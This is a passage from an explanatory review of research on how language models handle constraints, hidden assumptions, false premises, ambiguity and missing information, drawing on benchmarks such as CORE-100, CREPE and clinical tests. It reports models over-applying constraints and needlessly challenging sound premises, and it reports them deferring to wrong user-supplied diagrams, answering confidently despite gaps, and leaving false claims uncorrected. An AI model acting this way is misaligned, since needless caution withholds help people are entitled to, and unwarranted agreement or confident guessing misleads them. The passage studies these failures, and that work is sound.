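In the accountant's case, the request includes the purchase prices, and the model infers from the words "delivery vans" that the company uses the vans for business. The request doesn't include whether the company owns or leases them, and the answer depends on this, so the accountant opens the contract file. The check takes a few minutes if the list is short. A model can easily produce 20 conditions, which nobody will check, so it helps to ask how the answer would change if each one were false and to ignore those that make no difference.

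Intelligence analysts have long used a similar technique called the key assumptions check, in which a team lists the assumptions behind its judgement and asks whether each is justified. Training manuals recommend it, but few controlled studies have tested it, so its use by analysts is weak evidence that listing assumptions improves decisions by people or models.

A language model may leave the deciding condition off its list, or list it without it affecting the decision. The probe experiments described earlier give some reason to expect the second failure. The model may also list a condition that doesn't apply to the case and then follow it.

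### Why correct answers can mislead

The usual test scores only cases where a constraint applies, so a model that always chooses the cautious option does well. A paired test of the car-wash question adds a version where the user is going to the car wash only to buy a gift card. A model that follows the constraint should then switch from driving to walking.

Li and colleagues therefore measure two rates. In their notation, pA is how often a model chooses the constrained action (here, driving) when the constraint is present, and pR is how often it chooses the same action after a small edit has removed the constraint. Selectivity is the difference between them:

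S = pA − pR

A model that always responds correctly to the constraint has a selectivity of 1. A model that ignores it has a selectivity of 0, even if it always chooses the constrained action and so gets every question in the usual test right. Balanced accuracy puts the same information on an accuracy scale by averaging the correct answers in the two versions:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (pA + (1 − pR)) = (1 + S) / 2

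Subtracting this from pA shows how far the usual score overstates the paired one:

pA − balanced accuracy = ½ × (pR − (1 − pA))

pR is the rate of over-application, and 1 − pA is the rate of missed constraints. The gap is therefore half the difference between them, (pR − (1 − pA))/2, and the usual score is too high for any model that over-applies constraints more often than it misses them.

Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score on the usual test (pA = 1.00), but its pR of 0.18 gives it a selectivity of 0.82 and a balanced accuracy of 0.91. Its balanced accuracy is 0.09 lower than its pA, which is half the difference between its pR (0.18) and its error rate on the usual test (zero).

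A model can perform poorly and still have a small gap. If it misses 20% of constraints and over-applies 20%, the two errors cancel and the gap is zero. Selectivity reflects both errors but weights them equally, which may not suit a job where a missed constraint does far more harm than an unnecessary precaution.

### The CORE-100 benchmark

The rewrites in the 500-prompt stress test changed much more than the constraint. To measure selectivity properly, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 everyday scenarios, each with two versions that differ by one small edit. In one pair, the edit changes a couch to a lamp, which a person can carry. The two versions differ in length by a quarter of a word on average.

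Each scenario has two further versions. One adds a clause stating the constraint, such as that the couch is far too heavy to carry, and the other adds an irrelevant clause of similar length, such as one giving the colour of the couch's cover. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of the information from the effect of the extra words.

Human raters determined the correct answers. Five raters from a pool of 22 trained annotators judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios, and no rater saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. A scenario qualified only if at least four of the five agreed on the action and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed. The researchers fixed the selection rule before querying any model, but they lowered the required rating for natural wording after seeing how the raters had scored it.

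CORE-100 excludes scenarios whose constraints hold only some of the time. The researchers dropped one about replacing a watch battery at a jewellery store because many such stores do offer the service, and another about a fracture because many urgent-care clinics treat simple ones. CORE-100 therefore tests whether a model uses a clear constraint selectively, not how it handles a doubtful one. Professionals will recognise doubtful constraints from their own work, where they belong under "unknown".

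The raters chose the constrained action in 96.5% of judgements when the constraint was present and in 9.8% when it was absent. Their selectivity was therefore 0.867, but this figure is biased upward because the same judgements were used to choose which scenarios to keep.

In July 2026, the researchers tested ten models. Each had to choose between two labelled options, seven times per version. A simple program read the choices, so no second model had to interpret them.

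| Model | pA | pR | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | pA minus balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 | 0.055 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 | 0.043 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 0.092 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 | 0.090 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 | 0.083 |
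| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 | 0.075 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 | 0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 | 0.111 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 0.099 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 | |

All ten models over-applied constraints more often than they missed them, so the usual score, pA, overstates how well each one did. Ranking them by balanced accuracy instead moves Claude Opus 4.6 from first to fourth and DeepSeek R1 from fifth to second. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above the human raters, and the difference was well within the uncertainty of its score.

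Repeating the question would seldom expose these errors. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 usually chose the constrained action in both versions. Across all its prompts, it answered 95.0% correctly at least five times out of seven, and also 95.0% correctly all seven times. It answered the remaining prompts incorrectly nearly every time.

Over-application was similar for all five kinds of constraint, averaging between 19% and 28%, but the constraints the models missed were mostly presence constraints, as in the stress test. The average pA for presence constraints was 0.73, compared with at least 0.92 for every other kind, and GPT-5.4 scored only 0.47. When the user wanted new tyres fitted at a shop across the street, the models recommended driving there in only 46% of replies on average.

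Stating the constraint helped the models that tended to miss it. Compared with adding an irrelevant clause, it raised the rate of correct answers by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B, and by at most 7 for the others. The irrelevant clause had almost no effect. The researchers added these clauses only where the constraint applied, so the result doesn't show how to stop a model from obeying a constraint that is absent.

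### A preregistered test of the prompts

Getting a model to produce the constraint itself is harder than telling it the constraint. Li and colleagues tested three instructions on GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1. One told the model to think step by step, another to list the conditions necessary for the goal before answering, and the third to break the goal down into the steps or resources it requires. The researchers registered the analysis in advance and corrected for the likelihood that 12 comparisons would produce an apparent effect by chance.

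They also tried a counterfactual check, which told the model to imagine the most prominent resource or place was unavailable and consider whether its answer would still achieve the goal. They excluded this check from the main analysis because its wording hints at the contrast under test. The table shows how much each instruction changed selectivity.

| Model | Selectivity without instruction | Think step by step | List the conditions | Break down the goal | Counterfactual check |
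|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.637 | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 | −0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.610 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 | +0.009 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.816 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 | +0.026 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.843 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 | −0.311 |

Only one of the 12 main comparisons remained statistically significant after the correction, a gain of 0.041 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.07) when DeepSeek R1 broke down the goal. Six of the 12 estimates were negative. Listing the conditions, the procedure this section began with, produced no reliable gain on any of the four models. Its best result was on Claude Opus 4.6, where the interval of −0.04 to +0.10 does not rule out a moderate benefit.

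Listing constraints can do harm that the usual test would miss. The instruction to list them left GPT-5.4's pA almost unchanged (+0.004) but raised its over-application (acting on constraints that do not apply) by 0.049. The resulting loss of selectivity is statistically significant before the correction but not after it. The counterfactual check, which tells the model to imagine that a resource is unavailable, did far more damage to DeepSeek R1. Its over-application rose from 12% to about 43% of replies, while its pA hardly changed.

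Listing barely raised GPT-5.4's pA, though the model had plenty of room to improve on presence constraints, the cases that listing is meant to catch. It was right 47% of the time on the 16 presence scenarios and practically every time on the other four kinds, so almost all of its misses came from presence scenarios. The 0.004 rise in pA amounts to recovering about one in 20 of those misses. The researchers explain the lack of improvement by saying that the model was already near the maximum, which is true of its overall average of 0.92 but not of presence constraints.

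The answer format may explain part of this, although this is an inference the researchers do not discuss. They required the choice on the first line of the reply and added each instruction before an otherwise unchanged question. A model that followed the format and did no hidden reasoning would have chosen before writing any list, the same conflict that seems to have undermined Jo's STAR instructions in the longer product prompt. The results partly fit this explanation. GPT-5.4's pA rose by the same 0.004 under all four instructions, while DeepSeek R1, which always writes out its reasoning first, had both the only reliable gain and the largest loss. Letting every model finish its list before choosing would test the procedure more fairly.

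The researchers also tried only one wording of each instruction, on everyday scenarios, and nobody checked the lists. Their result is evidence against relying only on a sentence added to the prompt, but it doesn't show whether a list would help if someone checked it.

### The same prompt on the earlier test

The listing prompt had looked much better on the 500-prompt stress test, where Li and colleagues counted a prompt as correct only if all ten replies were right.

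| Model | All 500 prompts | Constraint present | Constraint removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% → 74.8% | 71.8% → 82.4% | 58.9% → 70.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.2% → 57.8% | 66.9% → 57.0% | 28.4% → 58.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% → 74.8% | 84.5% → 84.5% | 60.3% → 61.7% |

Llama 4 Scout's overall gain came wholly from prompts in which the constraint was absent. Where a constraint applied, the instruction made the model do worse by about ten percentage points. An organisation that looked only at the overall scores in the first column might adopt the instruction for both GPT-5.4 and Llama, even though it made Llama miss more constraints.

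GPT-5.4, however, improved on both kinds of prompt, so its gain remains when the score is split. The contrast with CORE-100 must come from something else, and the researchers say they cannot attribute it to one factor. The earlier prompts were not controlled pairs, and a model can also score higher under the all-ten rule by becoming more consistent. The models also answered in free text, so GPT-5.4 could have written its list before deciding. If the answer format did make the prompts less effective on CORE-100, some of the earlier gain may have been real.

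### A companion study that found much greater harm

In the companion study, Li, Krishnan and Padman tried the same four kinds of instruction on ten models, for 40 combinations. They drew 100 scenarios from the stress test and called the set CORE100. It appears to differ from the validated benchmark, CORE-100, since they collected their data in May 2026, before the benchmark's scenarios were final.

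They report almost no benefit and severe harm. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy where the constraint applied rose by 0.01 to 0.04, depending on the instruction. Their measure of harm where it didn't apply rose by 0.42 to 0.48. They define that measure in two slightly different ways, but the harm is very large under both. The difference from the validated benchmark is clearest in the listing results for the four models that both studies tested.

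| Model | Rise in over-application on CORE-100 | Harm reported in the companion study |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.027 | 0.351 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.036 | 0.534 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.049 | 0.447 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.013 | 0.544 |

Li, Krishnan and Padman propose that every instruction makes the model mention the constraint, whether or not it applies, and that mentioning it leads to the cautious answer. They found mentions in 84% to 96% of replies, but they counted one whenever a reply shared two content words with a description of the constraint. A reply about buying a gift card at the car wash could easily meet that test just by naming the place, so the count may overstate how often models raised the constraint.

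They also varied the reasoning limit for four models from 256 to 16,384 tokens. With the constraint removed, accuracy was at most 0.22 at every limit, down from between 0.60 and 0.79 in the ordinary runs, and raising the limit made little difference. Taken at face value, this means reasoning makes models apply constraints almost regardless of the facts.

The results for DeepSeek R1 are a strong reason for doubt. The model has no setting for the amount of reasoning, and according to the study, the requested allowance had no effect on it. It should therefore have done much the same thing in the ordinary runs and the reasoning test. But with the constraint removed, its accuracy was 0.76 in the ordinary runs and between 0.17 and 0.20 in the reasoning test. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 also include an accuracy of −0.02, which is impossible.

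#### Could the grading explain the difference?

The companion study used a single language model, Qwen3-32B, to grade all of its roughly 208,000 replies. Li and colleagues later found that telling such a judge the scenario's original constraint can make it mark correct answers as wrong. They tested GPT-5.4 on a sample of 480 CORE-100 replies for which they already knew the model's choice. When GPT-5.4 was given only the question, the correct answer and the reply, it graded all 480 correctly. When its instructions also contained the original constraint, it marked as wrong 95 of the 96 correct answers to versions without that constraint. It still graded every reply correctly in the versions where the constraint applied.

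A judge with this defect would produce the pattern in the companion study, where accuracy collapses when the constraint is absent and holds steady when it is present. But this explanation is an inference, and it does not easily fit the ordinary runs. The same judge model scored those runs at 0.51 to 0.87 accuracy with the constraint removed, which would be impossible if it had always enforced the original constraint. The defect could explain the difference only if it affected the runs with added instructions or reasoning settings but not the ordinary ones. Li, Krishnan and Padman do not say what information the judge received about constraint-removed items in either set of runs.

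The earlier stress test makes some problem of this kind more likely. Qwen3-32B was the judge there too, and the listing prompt improved GPT-5.4's score on constraint-removed prompts by 12 percentage points. In the companion study, which used scenarios from the same source, listing severely harmed the same model's performance on such prompts. It is hard to see how a change in the model's behaviour could produce both results. If a reply discussed the original constraint at length before correctly setting it aside, the judge may also have mistaken the discussion for the decision.

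Regrading the saved replies with a judge that isn't shown the constraint would settle the matter. Until then, the harm of 0.4 to 0.5 is not a sound estimate of what these prompts do, and the reasoning test is not good evidence about thinking. CORE-100 is more reliable because a program read the models' choices directly. It found one case of severe harm, the counterfactual check on DeepSeek R1, so the worry about over-application is justified even if the companion study's figures are wrong.

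### Checking the items on the list

The prompts described so far have the model list conditions and then answer, with nothing to prevent it from including an unsupported condition or ignoring a sound one. *Audit-of-Understanding* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) adds a check between the list and the answer.

The method has three stages. The model first lists the assumptions, facts and intermediate goals needed to solve the problem, leaving out trivial ones. It then labels each as supported or missing and gives a short reason, using only the question and its clear implications. Finally, it answers using only the supported items. If an essential item is missing, it must give a conditional answer or explain why it cannot give an exact one. The last rule is useful in professional work. If a question doesn't state who owns the vans, "the deduction is X if the company owns the vans"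 is far better than stating X with confidence.

Abdaljalil and colleagues prove that, if the audit is perfect, no unsupported assumption can enter the reasoning. The proof assumes that the answer depends only on the question and the approved items. A real model still has the rejected items in its context and may use them anyway. Their analysis of imperfect audits is more informative. In simplified form, it limits the expected extra loss compared with a perfect audit:

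extra loss ≤ sum of (b × u) + sum of (a × n × d)

For each assumption, b is the chance that the audit accepts it when it is unsupported, and u is the chance that it is unsupported and would then affect the answer. In the second sum, which covers the opposite mistake, a is the chance that the audit rejects a supported assumption, n is the chance that the answer needs it, and d is the largest loss that leaving it out could cause. A stricter audit lowers b but usually raises a.

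The audit prompt forbids outside knowledge, which suits arithmetic problems that contain all the necessary facts but can cause problems with implicit constraints. Nothing in the car-wash question states that the car must be at the car wash. A strict auditor could mark that condition as missing, and the model would then have to answer without it. The study acknowledges that the method is limited in checking assumptions that a question needs but doesn't state. For professional tasks, keeping an unstated condition on the list as "inferred" or "unknown" and looking for evidence, as in the four steps above, would make more sense.

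The experiments covered three small models on three sets of arithmetic word problems. The headline gain of 45 percentage points is over self-consistency, which takes the most common of 20 answers and performed unusually badly here. Compared with a single step-by-step answer, the method improved Mistral-7B by only 4 to 8 points, to between 48% and 74%, and the gains on Phi-3.5 were marginal. Oddly, DeepSeek-7B scored 90% on problems described as high-school level but 68% on fourth-grade ones. The experiments didn't include a version that wrote the list but skipped the audit, so we can't tell whether the audit itself helped.

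#### Silent assumptions in data work

Agents that prepare data offer a more realistic test, because a wrong assumption about a file can spoil everything built on it. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman give the example of a file listing the members of the S&P 500 share index, where each row contains a date and a long string of company symbols separated by commas. If an agent assumes a more common layout, its program might crash, and someone would investigate. But the program might also read only the first symbol in each row and produce a normal-looking table that tracks one company instead of the index. The paper calls this silent assumption failure, because the wrong result comes with no warning.

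The benchmark has 33 tasks in ten families, covering subjects such as river flow, loans and food inspections. It scores whether the data are correct separately from whether the agent warns about hazards in them. This is useful because an agent can produce correct data without mentioning an important limitation, or give an appropriate warning about data it got wrong.

Chen and Arifuzzaman compared an ordinary agent with one that followed a cycle of planning, running, verifying and resolving. The planning step turns the request into a list of the goals, the files likely to matter and the topics the answer should cover. The agent then does the work, and may depart from the plan if the data contradict it. In the verification step, a model reads the submitted answer alongside the result of an automatic format check. The last step either sends the work back with corrections or refers it to a person.

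The cycle raised the share of relevant hazards that Claude Haiku 4.5 warned about from 0.74 to 0.90 overall, and from 0.57 to 0.74 on tasks whose instructions gave no hint of the hazard. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.85 overall without the cycle. The smaller model was evidently able to give many of these warnings but did not do so without the cycle.

The average task score also rose, from 0.71 to 0.90. Planning added 0.103 and the verify-and-retry step only 0.011, while tasks that got worse subtracted 0.019. Another 0.087 came from a more tolerant program for reading answers. The ordinary agent had wrapped acceptable answers in an extra layer of formatting in 15% of its runs, and the original program rejected them. Nearly half of the gain therefore had nothing to do with assumptions. The researchers could not recalculate the rate of warnings with this fault corrected, so the fault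 may have contributed to the improvement in that rate too.

The cycle did not help the two weaker models tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tended to stop after a couple of steps, and GPT-4o-mini filled its context before it could submit a usable answer. The measure of warnings counts only hazards that were really there, so an agent that warned about everything would score well. CORE-100 was built to avoid this weakness. A paired version of the measure would repeat each task with the hazard removed from the file and count the warnings the agent still gave.

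The verification step probably contributed so little because it checked the answer and its format, not the data. Chen and Arifuzzaman suggest having it run small checks on the files the agent has produced, but they have not tested this. For the share index, such a check could count the companies recorded for each date, and would find one where there should be about 500.

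## Questioning the premises and asking for missing information

A list of conditions often includes some that the model cannot confirm. The request may rest on a false premise, have more than one meaning, or leave out a fact. Each of these problems needs a different response.

A false premise needs correcting. Suppose an engineer asks why a beam cracked, but the attached inspection report shows that the beam is intact and a bolt sheared. A suitable instruction would be: "If my documents contradict something I have assumed, quote the passage and wait for my reply before you answer."

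A language model should ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. For example, if a finance director asks for last year's revenue at a company whose financial year ends in June, "last year" could mean the financial year or the calendar year, and the two give different figures. The user could include an instruction such as "If my request has two reasonable readings that lead to different answers, ask me which one I mean."

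When a fact is missing, the model can ask for it or explain how the answer depends on it. For example, a pharmacist might ask for a child's dose of a medicine without giving the child's weight, which the dose depends on. The instruction could be: "If the answer depends on a fact I have not given, ask for it, or show how the answer changes with it."

Some missing facts cannot change the conclusion. Suppose a guideline recommends a scan for anyone who scores at least three points, and a patient already has four with one test result outstanding. If that result can only add points, the doctor can order the scan now. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) includes both decidable and undecidable clinical cases with missing information. Of the 125 errors it classifies, 102 came from assuming a plausible value for a missing item and drawing a firm conclusion from it. In 18 others, the model declined to decide because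 information was missing, or chose a more severe conclusion as a precaution. To avoid both mistakes, the model has to try the possible values, including unlikely ones, and check whether the conclusion changes.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

Models rarely ask for clarification unprompted. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of which had more than one reading. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Each model answered the questions in one test and judged whether they were ambiguous in another, both with and without relevant Wikipedia passages. Another model, GPT-5-nano, recorded which answers contained a clarifying question. The table shows results for six of the ten models, in per cent.

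| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged clear | Asked for clarification on ambiguous questions | The same, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 48.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 38.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 94.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 69.6 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 38.4 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 31.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

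Su and Cardie conclude that models can detect that a question is ambiguous but do not show it. The second column suggests this ability is weaker than the first column implies, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. Averaging the two columns gives each of the ten models a balanced accuracy between 51% and 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but did so slightly more on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie also told the models to answer directly, which discourages clarifying questions, and they tested no models from 2026.

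Giving the models supporting passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but eight of the ten models asked for clarification even less often. Su and Cardie think models treat supporting text as a sign that the question can be answered. A model connected to a firm's files may therefore be less likely to point out information missing from them.

Documents do not always make a model overconfident. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) asks four models 1,500 questions about facts that a patient's record does not state, so the right response is always that the information is insufficient. All four gave that response more often with the full record than with no record, although GPT-4o-mini barely improved. They did better still with only the last visit, by 9 to 20 percentage points, which suggests supplying the relevant documents rather than everything available. But a model that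 always declined to answer would score perfectly on this test.

Models also fail to mention false premises in ordinary work. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine task that specified the output and discouraged extra commentary. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they stood alone and 10.0% inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 99.0% to 68.3%. The researchers tried up to ten task wordings per claim and appear to have counted a claim as uncorrected if the model failed to correct it under any of them, so the failure rate for a single request is probably lower. Even so, a firm whose template includes the instruction "return only the summary" should add a field for problems with the request.

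*It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* (2026), a short online tutorial, recommends first asking the model, in a separate turn, what information is missing and what the request assumes without confirmation. The model answers only after the user replies, and it marks the parts of its answer that depend on anything it listed. The tutorial sensibly tells users to check the listed items rather than assume they are right.

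### Why confidence does not reveal an unanswerable question

Having the model answer only when it is confident does not remove the need for the extra turn. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) distinguishes two errors, answering an answerable question incorrectly and answering a question that has no proper answer. The model's confidence helps detect incorrect answers but does little to identify unanswerable questions.

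Wagner tested five open-weight models with 2 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers set in training), which is small by current standards. Each received up to 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions. The main measure of confidence was the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer:

confidence = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

where each p is the probability the model gave to a token it wrote. Wagner trained one set of simple classifiers on confidence and another on the model's activations just before it answered. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

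| Signal | Detecting whether the answer is correct | Detecting whether the question is answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Activations before the answer | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

In the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, average confidence on a standardised scale was 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions. A cut-off strict enough to block the last group would also block many correct answers. Confidence reflects how predictable the wording is to the model, and a model can still produce familiar sentences about a well-known medicine when asked why it has an effect that it does not have. Confidence did help identify questions about invented countries (0.90 for Gemma), apparently because the unfamiliar names lowered it.

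Wagner also tried answering only when both signals were high enough:

answer only if answerability ≥ a and confidence ≥ c

where a and c are cut-offs chosen on separate questions. The aim was to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most half of those the model would get wrong. On Llama 3.1 8B, this rule kept 75% of the correct answers, against 31% for confidence alone. But the test set contained only 16 correct answers, so the difference is 12 answers against five. Statistical checks confirmed that the rule met both limits on just two of the five models.

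The near-perfect scores for activations are also much too generous, because the answerable and unanswerable questions used different vocabulary. A classifier that saw only their words scored 0.87. Wagner therefore tested the methods on CREPE, a collection of real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which contain false premises. On 500 questions with sound premises and 500 with false ones, confidence scored 0.50 to 0.58, the words alone 0.59, and activations 0.69 to 0.78 depending on the method. Asking the model directly whether the premise was false scored 0.43 to 0.67. The activations seem to contain some information that the models' answers do not reveal, but they are far from a reliable test.

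### Instructions to check premises

If a model can barely tell false premises from sound ones, an instruction to challenge false premises may make it challenge more premises of both kinds. Wagner tested this in a pilot on Llama 3.1 8B, with hypotheses fixed beforehand, and repeated it on Qwen2.5-7B. Each pilot used 120 CREPE questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones. The instruction told the model to point out any false assumption instead of answering.

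| When the model received the instruction | Llama: false premises challenged | Llama: sound questions challenged | Qwen: false premises challenged | Qwen: sound questions challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| On a random 35% of questions | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| On the 35% that activations marked as most doubtful | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

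Without the instruction, neither model explicitly challenged anything. With it, Llama challenged most of the false premises, but it also made false challenges, objecting to more than half of the sound questions. In one case it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. Qwen challenged sound questions slightly more often than questions with false premises.

In the last row, a classifier trained on other CREPE questions used the model's activations to select which questions received the instruction. This cut Llama's false challenges from 57% to 14%, but also cut the share of false premises challenged from 74% to 42%. The comparison with random selection shows that the improvement did not come just from giving the instruction less often. Wagner says the method roughly tripled the precision of the challenges. Llama's figures show a rise from 56% to 75% if precision has its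 usual meaning, the share of challenges that are justified.

A model can be right to challenge a premise and still correct it wrongly. When the models always received the instruction, an automatic comparison with the reference answers confirmed a correct challenge on only 47% of the false-premise questions for Llama and 61% for Qwen. The true figures may be higher because the comparison missed some valid paraphrases.

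A larger study suggests that indiscriminate challenges are not limited to small models. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, compared methods of checking premises on four sets of questions. Methods that did better on false premises tended to do worse on sound questions. The researchers traced the problem to the fact-checking step, where models reject premises they cannot prove. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 93% of false premises but accepted 33% of true ones, or 22% with reasoning turned on. It accepted 74% of true premises on simpler questions built from a database, and 76% when it could search the web.

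How much this matters depends on how common false premises are. Wang and colleagues found them in about 13 of 100 questions from real conversations with chatbots, which leaves a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 21%. They weighted each method's scores accordingly:

expected score = 0.13 × score on false premises + 0.87 × score on sound questions

By this measure, answering without any check was the best method. If Wagner's rates for Llama held at the same 13%, the model would make about five false challenges for every justified one when it always received the instruction, and about two when its activations were used to select which questions came with the instruction.

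Wang and colleagues acknowledge that false premises may be more common when laypeople ask about medicine or law. Their formula also gives the same weight to a point lost on either kind of question, although missing a false belief about cancer treatment could do far more harm than questioning a true one. The result is a good reason not to add a premise check to every request, but it does not rule one out where missing a false premise is dangerous.

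### Checking a diagram supplied by the user

A professional may supply a whole set of premises at once, such as a diagram of what causes what. In a Japanese conference paper that did not go through peer review, Igarashi and Ichikawa (2026), in *因果推論におけるLLMの構造的迎合の定量化とプロンプトによる抑制*, tested whether instructions to verify such a diagram reduce deference to it. They used five situations in which the selection of cases creates a misleading link. For example, if a college admits applicants who are strong in either sport or maths, the two talents can look opposed among its students even if they are unrelated in the population. For each situation, the researchers drew three wrong diagrams and gave them to four models with summary statistics. They measured deference as

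deference = share of claims matching the supplied diagram − share matching the true one

The baseline instruction to the models was to follow the diagram even if the statistics contradicted it. A second version was to treat the diagram as a hypothesis, propose a repair and give conclusions under both the original and repaired diagrams. A third was to give only the conclusions under the repaired diagram.

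Deference fell in all four models when they had to check the diagram and report both sets of conclusions. When they had to commit to the repaired version, deference stayed low in Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1-mini but rose again in Gemini 2.0 Flash. Part of the improvement came from most models making fewer causal claims when told to verify. GPT-4.1-mini returned to its earlier number of claims once it had to commit, while Llama 3.3 70B made even fewer, either because it declined to answer or because it broke the required format.

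The comparison favors the verification instructions. In the baseline, the researchers ordered the models to obey, which few users would do, and when a model gave both sets of conclusions, they scored the repaired set. They also never supplied a correct diagram, so the models might have "repaired" a sound one just as readily. Igarashi and Ichikawa recommend having the model list the conflicts before deciding. That is sensible for an analyst, who can check each conflict against the data before accepting a repair.

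### Committing too early in medicine

In medicine, premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models for it in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*. They took 990 multiple-choice questions from two medical sets and removed the correct option from half of them. The models could decline to choose, but on the altered questions they picked a wrong option 53% to 82% of the time.

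The researchers then told the models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. On average, the share of questions with no right answer on which the models still chose an option fell from about 70% to 48%. Four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on the intact questions, while Grok 3, which improved most, lost more.

Handler and colleagues also tested the models on 861 realistic health conversations. The models did worst when a question lacked detail but seemed harmless, answering without seeking clarification in 73% to 96% of such cases. In potentially urgent cases, they gave advice without appropriate escalation 5% to 36% of the time. A second instruction told them to recommend immediate care for possible emergencies and otherwise to state any uncertainty. It reduced premature closure by only four to eight percentage points over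 the whole set. With or without the instruction, the models asked for clarification or escalated in 3.5% of cases that already contained enough information, so it did not make them noticeably overcautious. GPT-5.4, one of the tested models, did the main grading.

Models can score much better on other tests. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) withholds half of the user's final message and counts confident answers that ignore the gap. Claude Opus 4.8 gave such answers 6% of the time, GPT-5.5 14%, Grok 4.3 16% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 28%. The test used only 50 prompts, so the intervals around these rates overlap considerably, and the ranking depends on which model grades the answers.

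A model that answers too early can miss a diagnosis it would have reached with more evidence. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), models received evidence in stages and could submit a diagnosis at any point. In 49% to 78% of the cases where a model submitted a wrong diagnosis too soon, it ranked the right one first once the remaining necessary evidence arrived.

*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a test of psychiatric cases, finds that models which hold back more often when information is insufficient generally also hold back more when they have enough to answer. The wording of the prompt in *ROUNDS* (2026) may help. It allows a model to abstain if the information does not settle the diagnosis, but not merely because the case is difficult. Longer reasoning is not a reliable fix. According to the tutorial on answerability, AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of 20 models, found that training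 models to reason reduced their abstention by 24% on average.

### What clarifying questions gain and cost

Software tests can show how much an answer to a clarifying question helps, because a program either passes its tests or fails. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The initial request left out important requirements. The agent could question a simulated client before starting, but then had to write the software without further help. The researchers ran two models under three conditions and counted the tasks for which the software passed every test.

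| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Initial request, no contact with the client | 6% | 5% |
| Initial request and clarifying questions | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between the first and last conditions for Luna and 52% for GLM. These gains are large, but the test probably exaggerates them. Some details, such as how to start the program and what form its output must take, may be available only from the client, and a useful program can fail the tests if the agent doesn't know them. The instructions also told the agents to ask about such details, the simulated client was always available, and a second model checked its replies. Even with questions, GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of nine models, passed only 67% of the tasks.

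An agent can also misunderstand the client's answers. Even when the client had fully disclosed a requirement that was missing from the request, the nine models explained it wrongly 2.8% to 6.4% of the time. If the agent restated the important answers before starting work, the client would have a chance to catch these errors.

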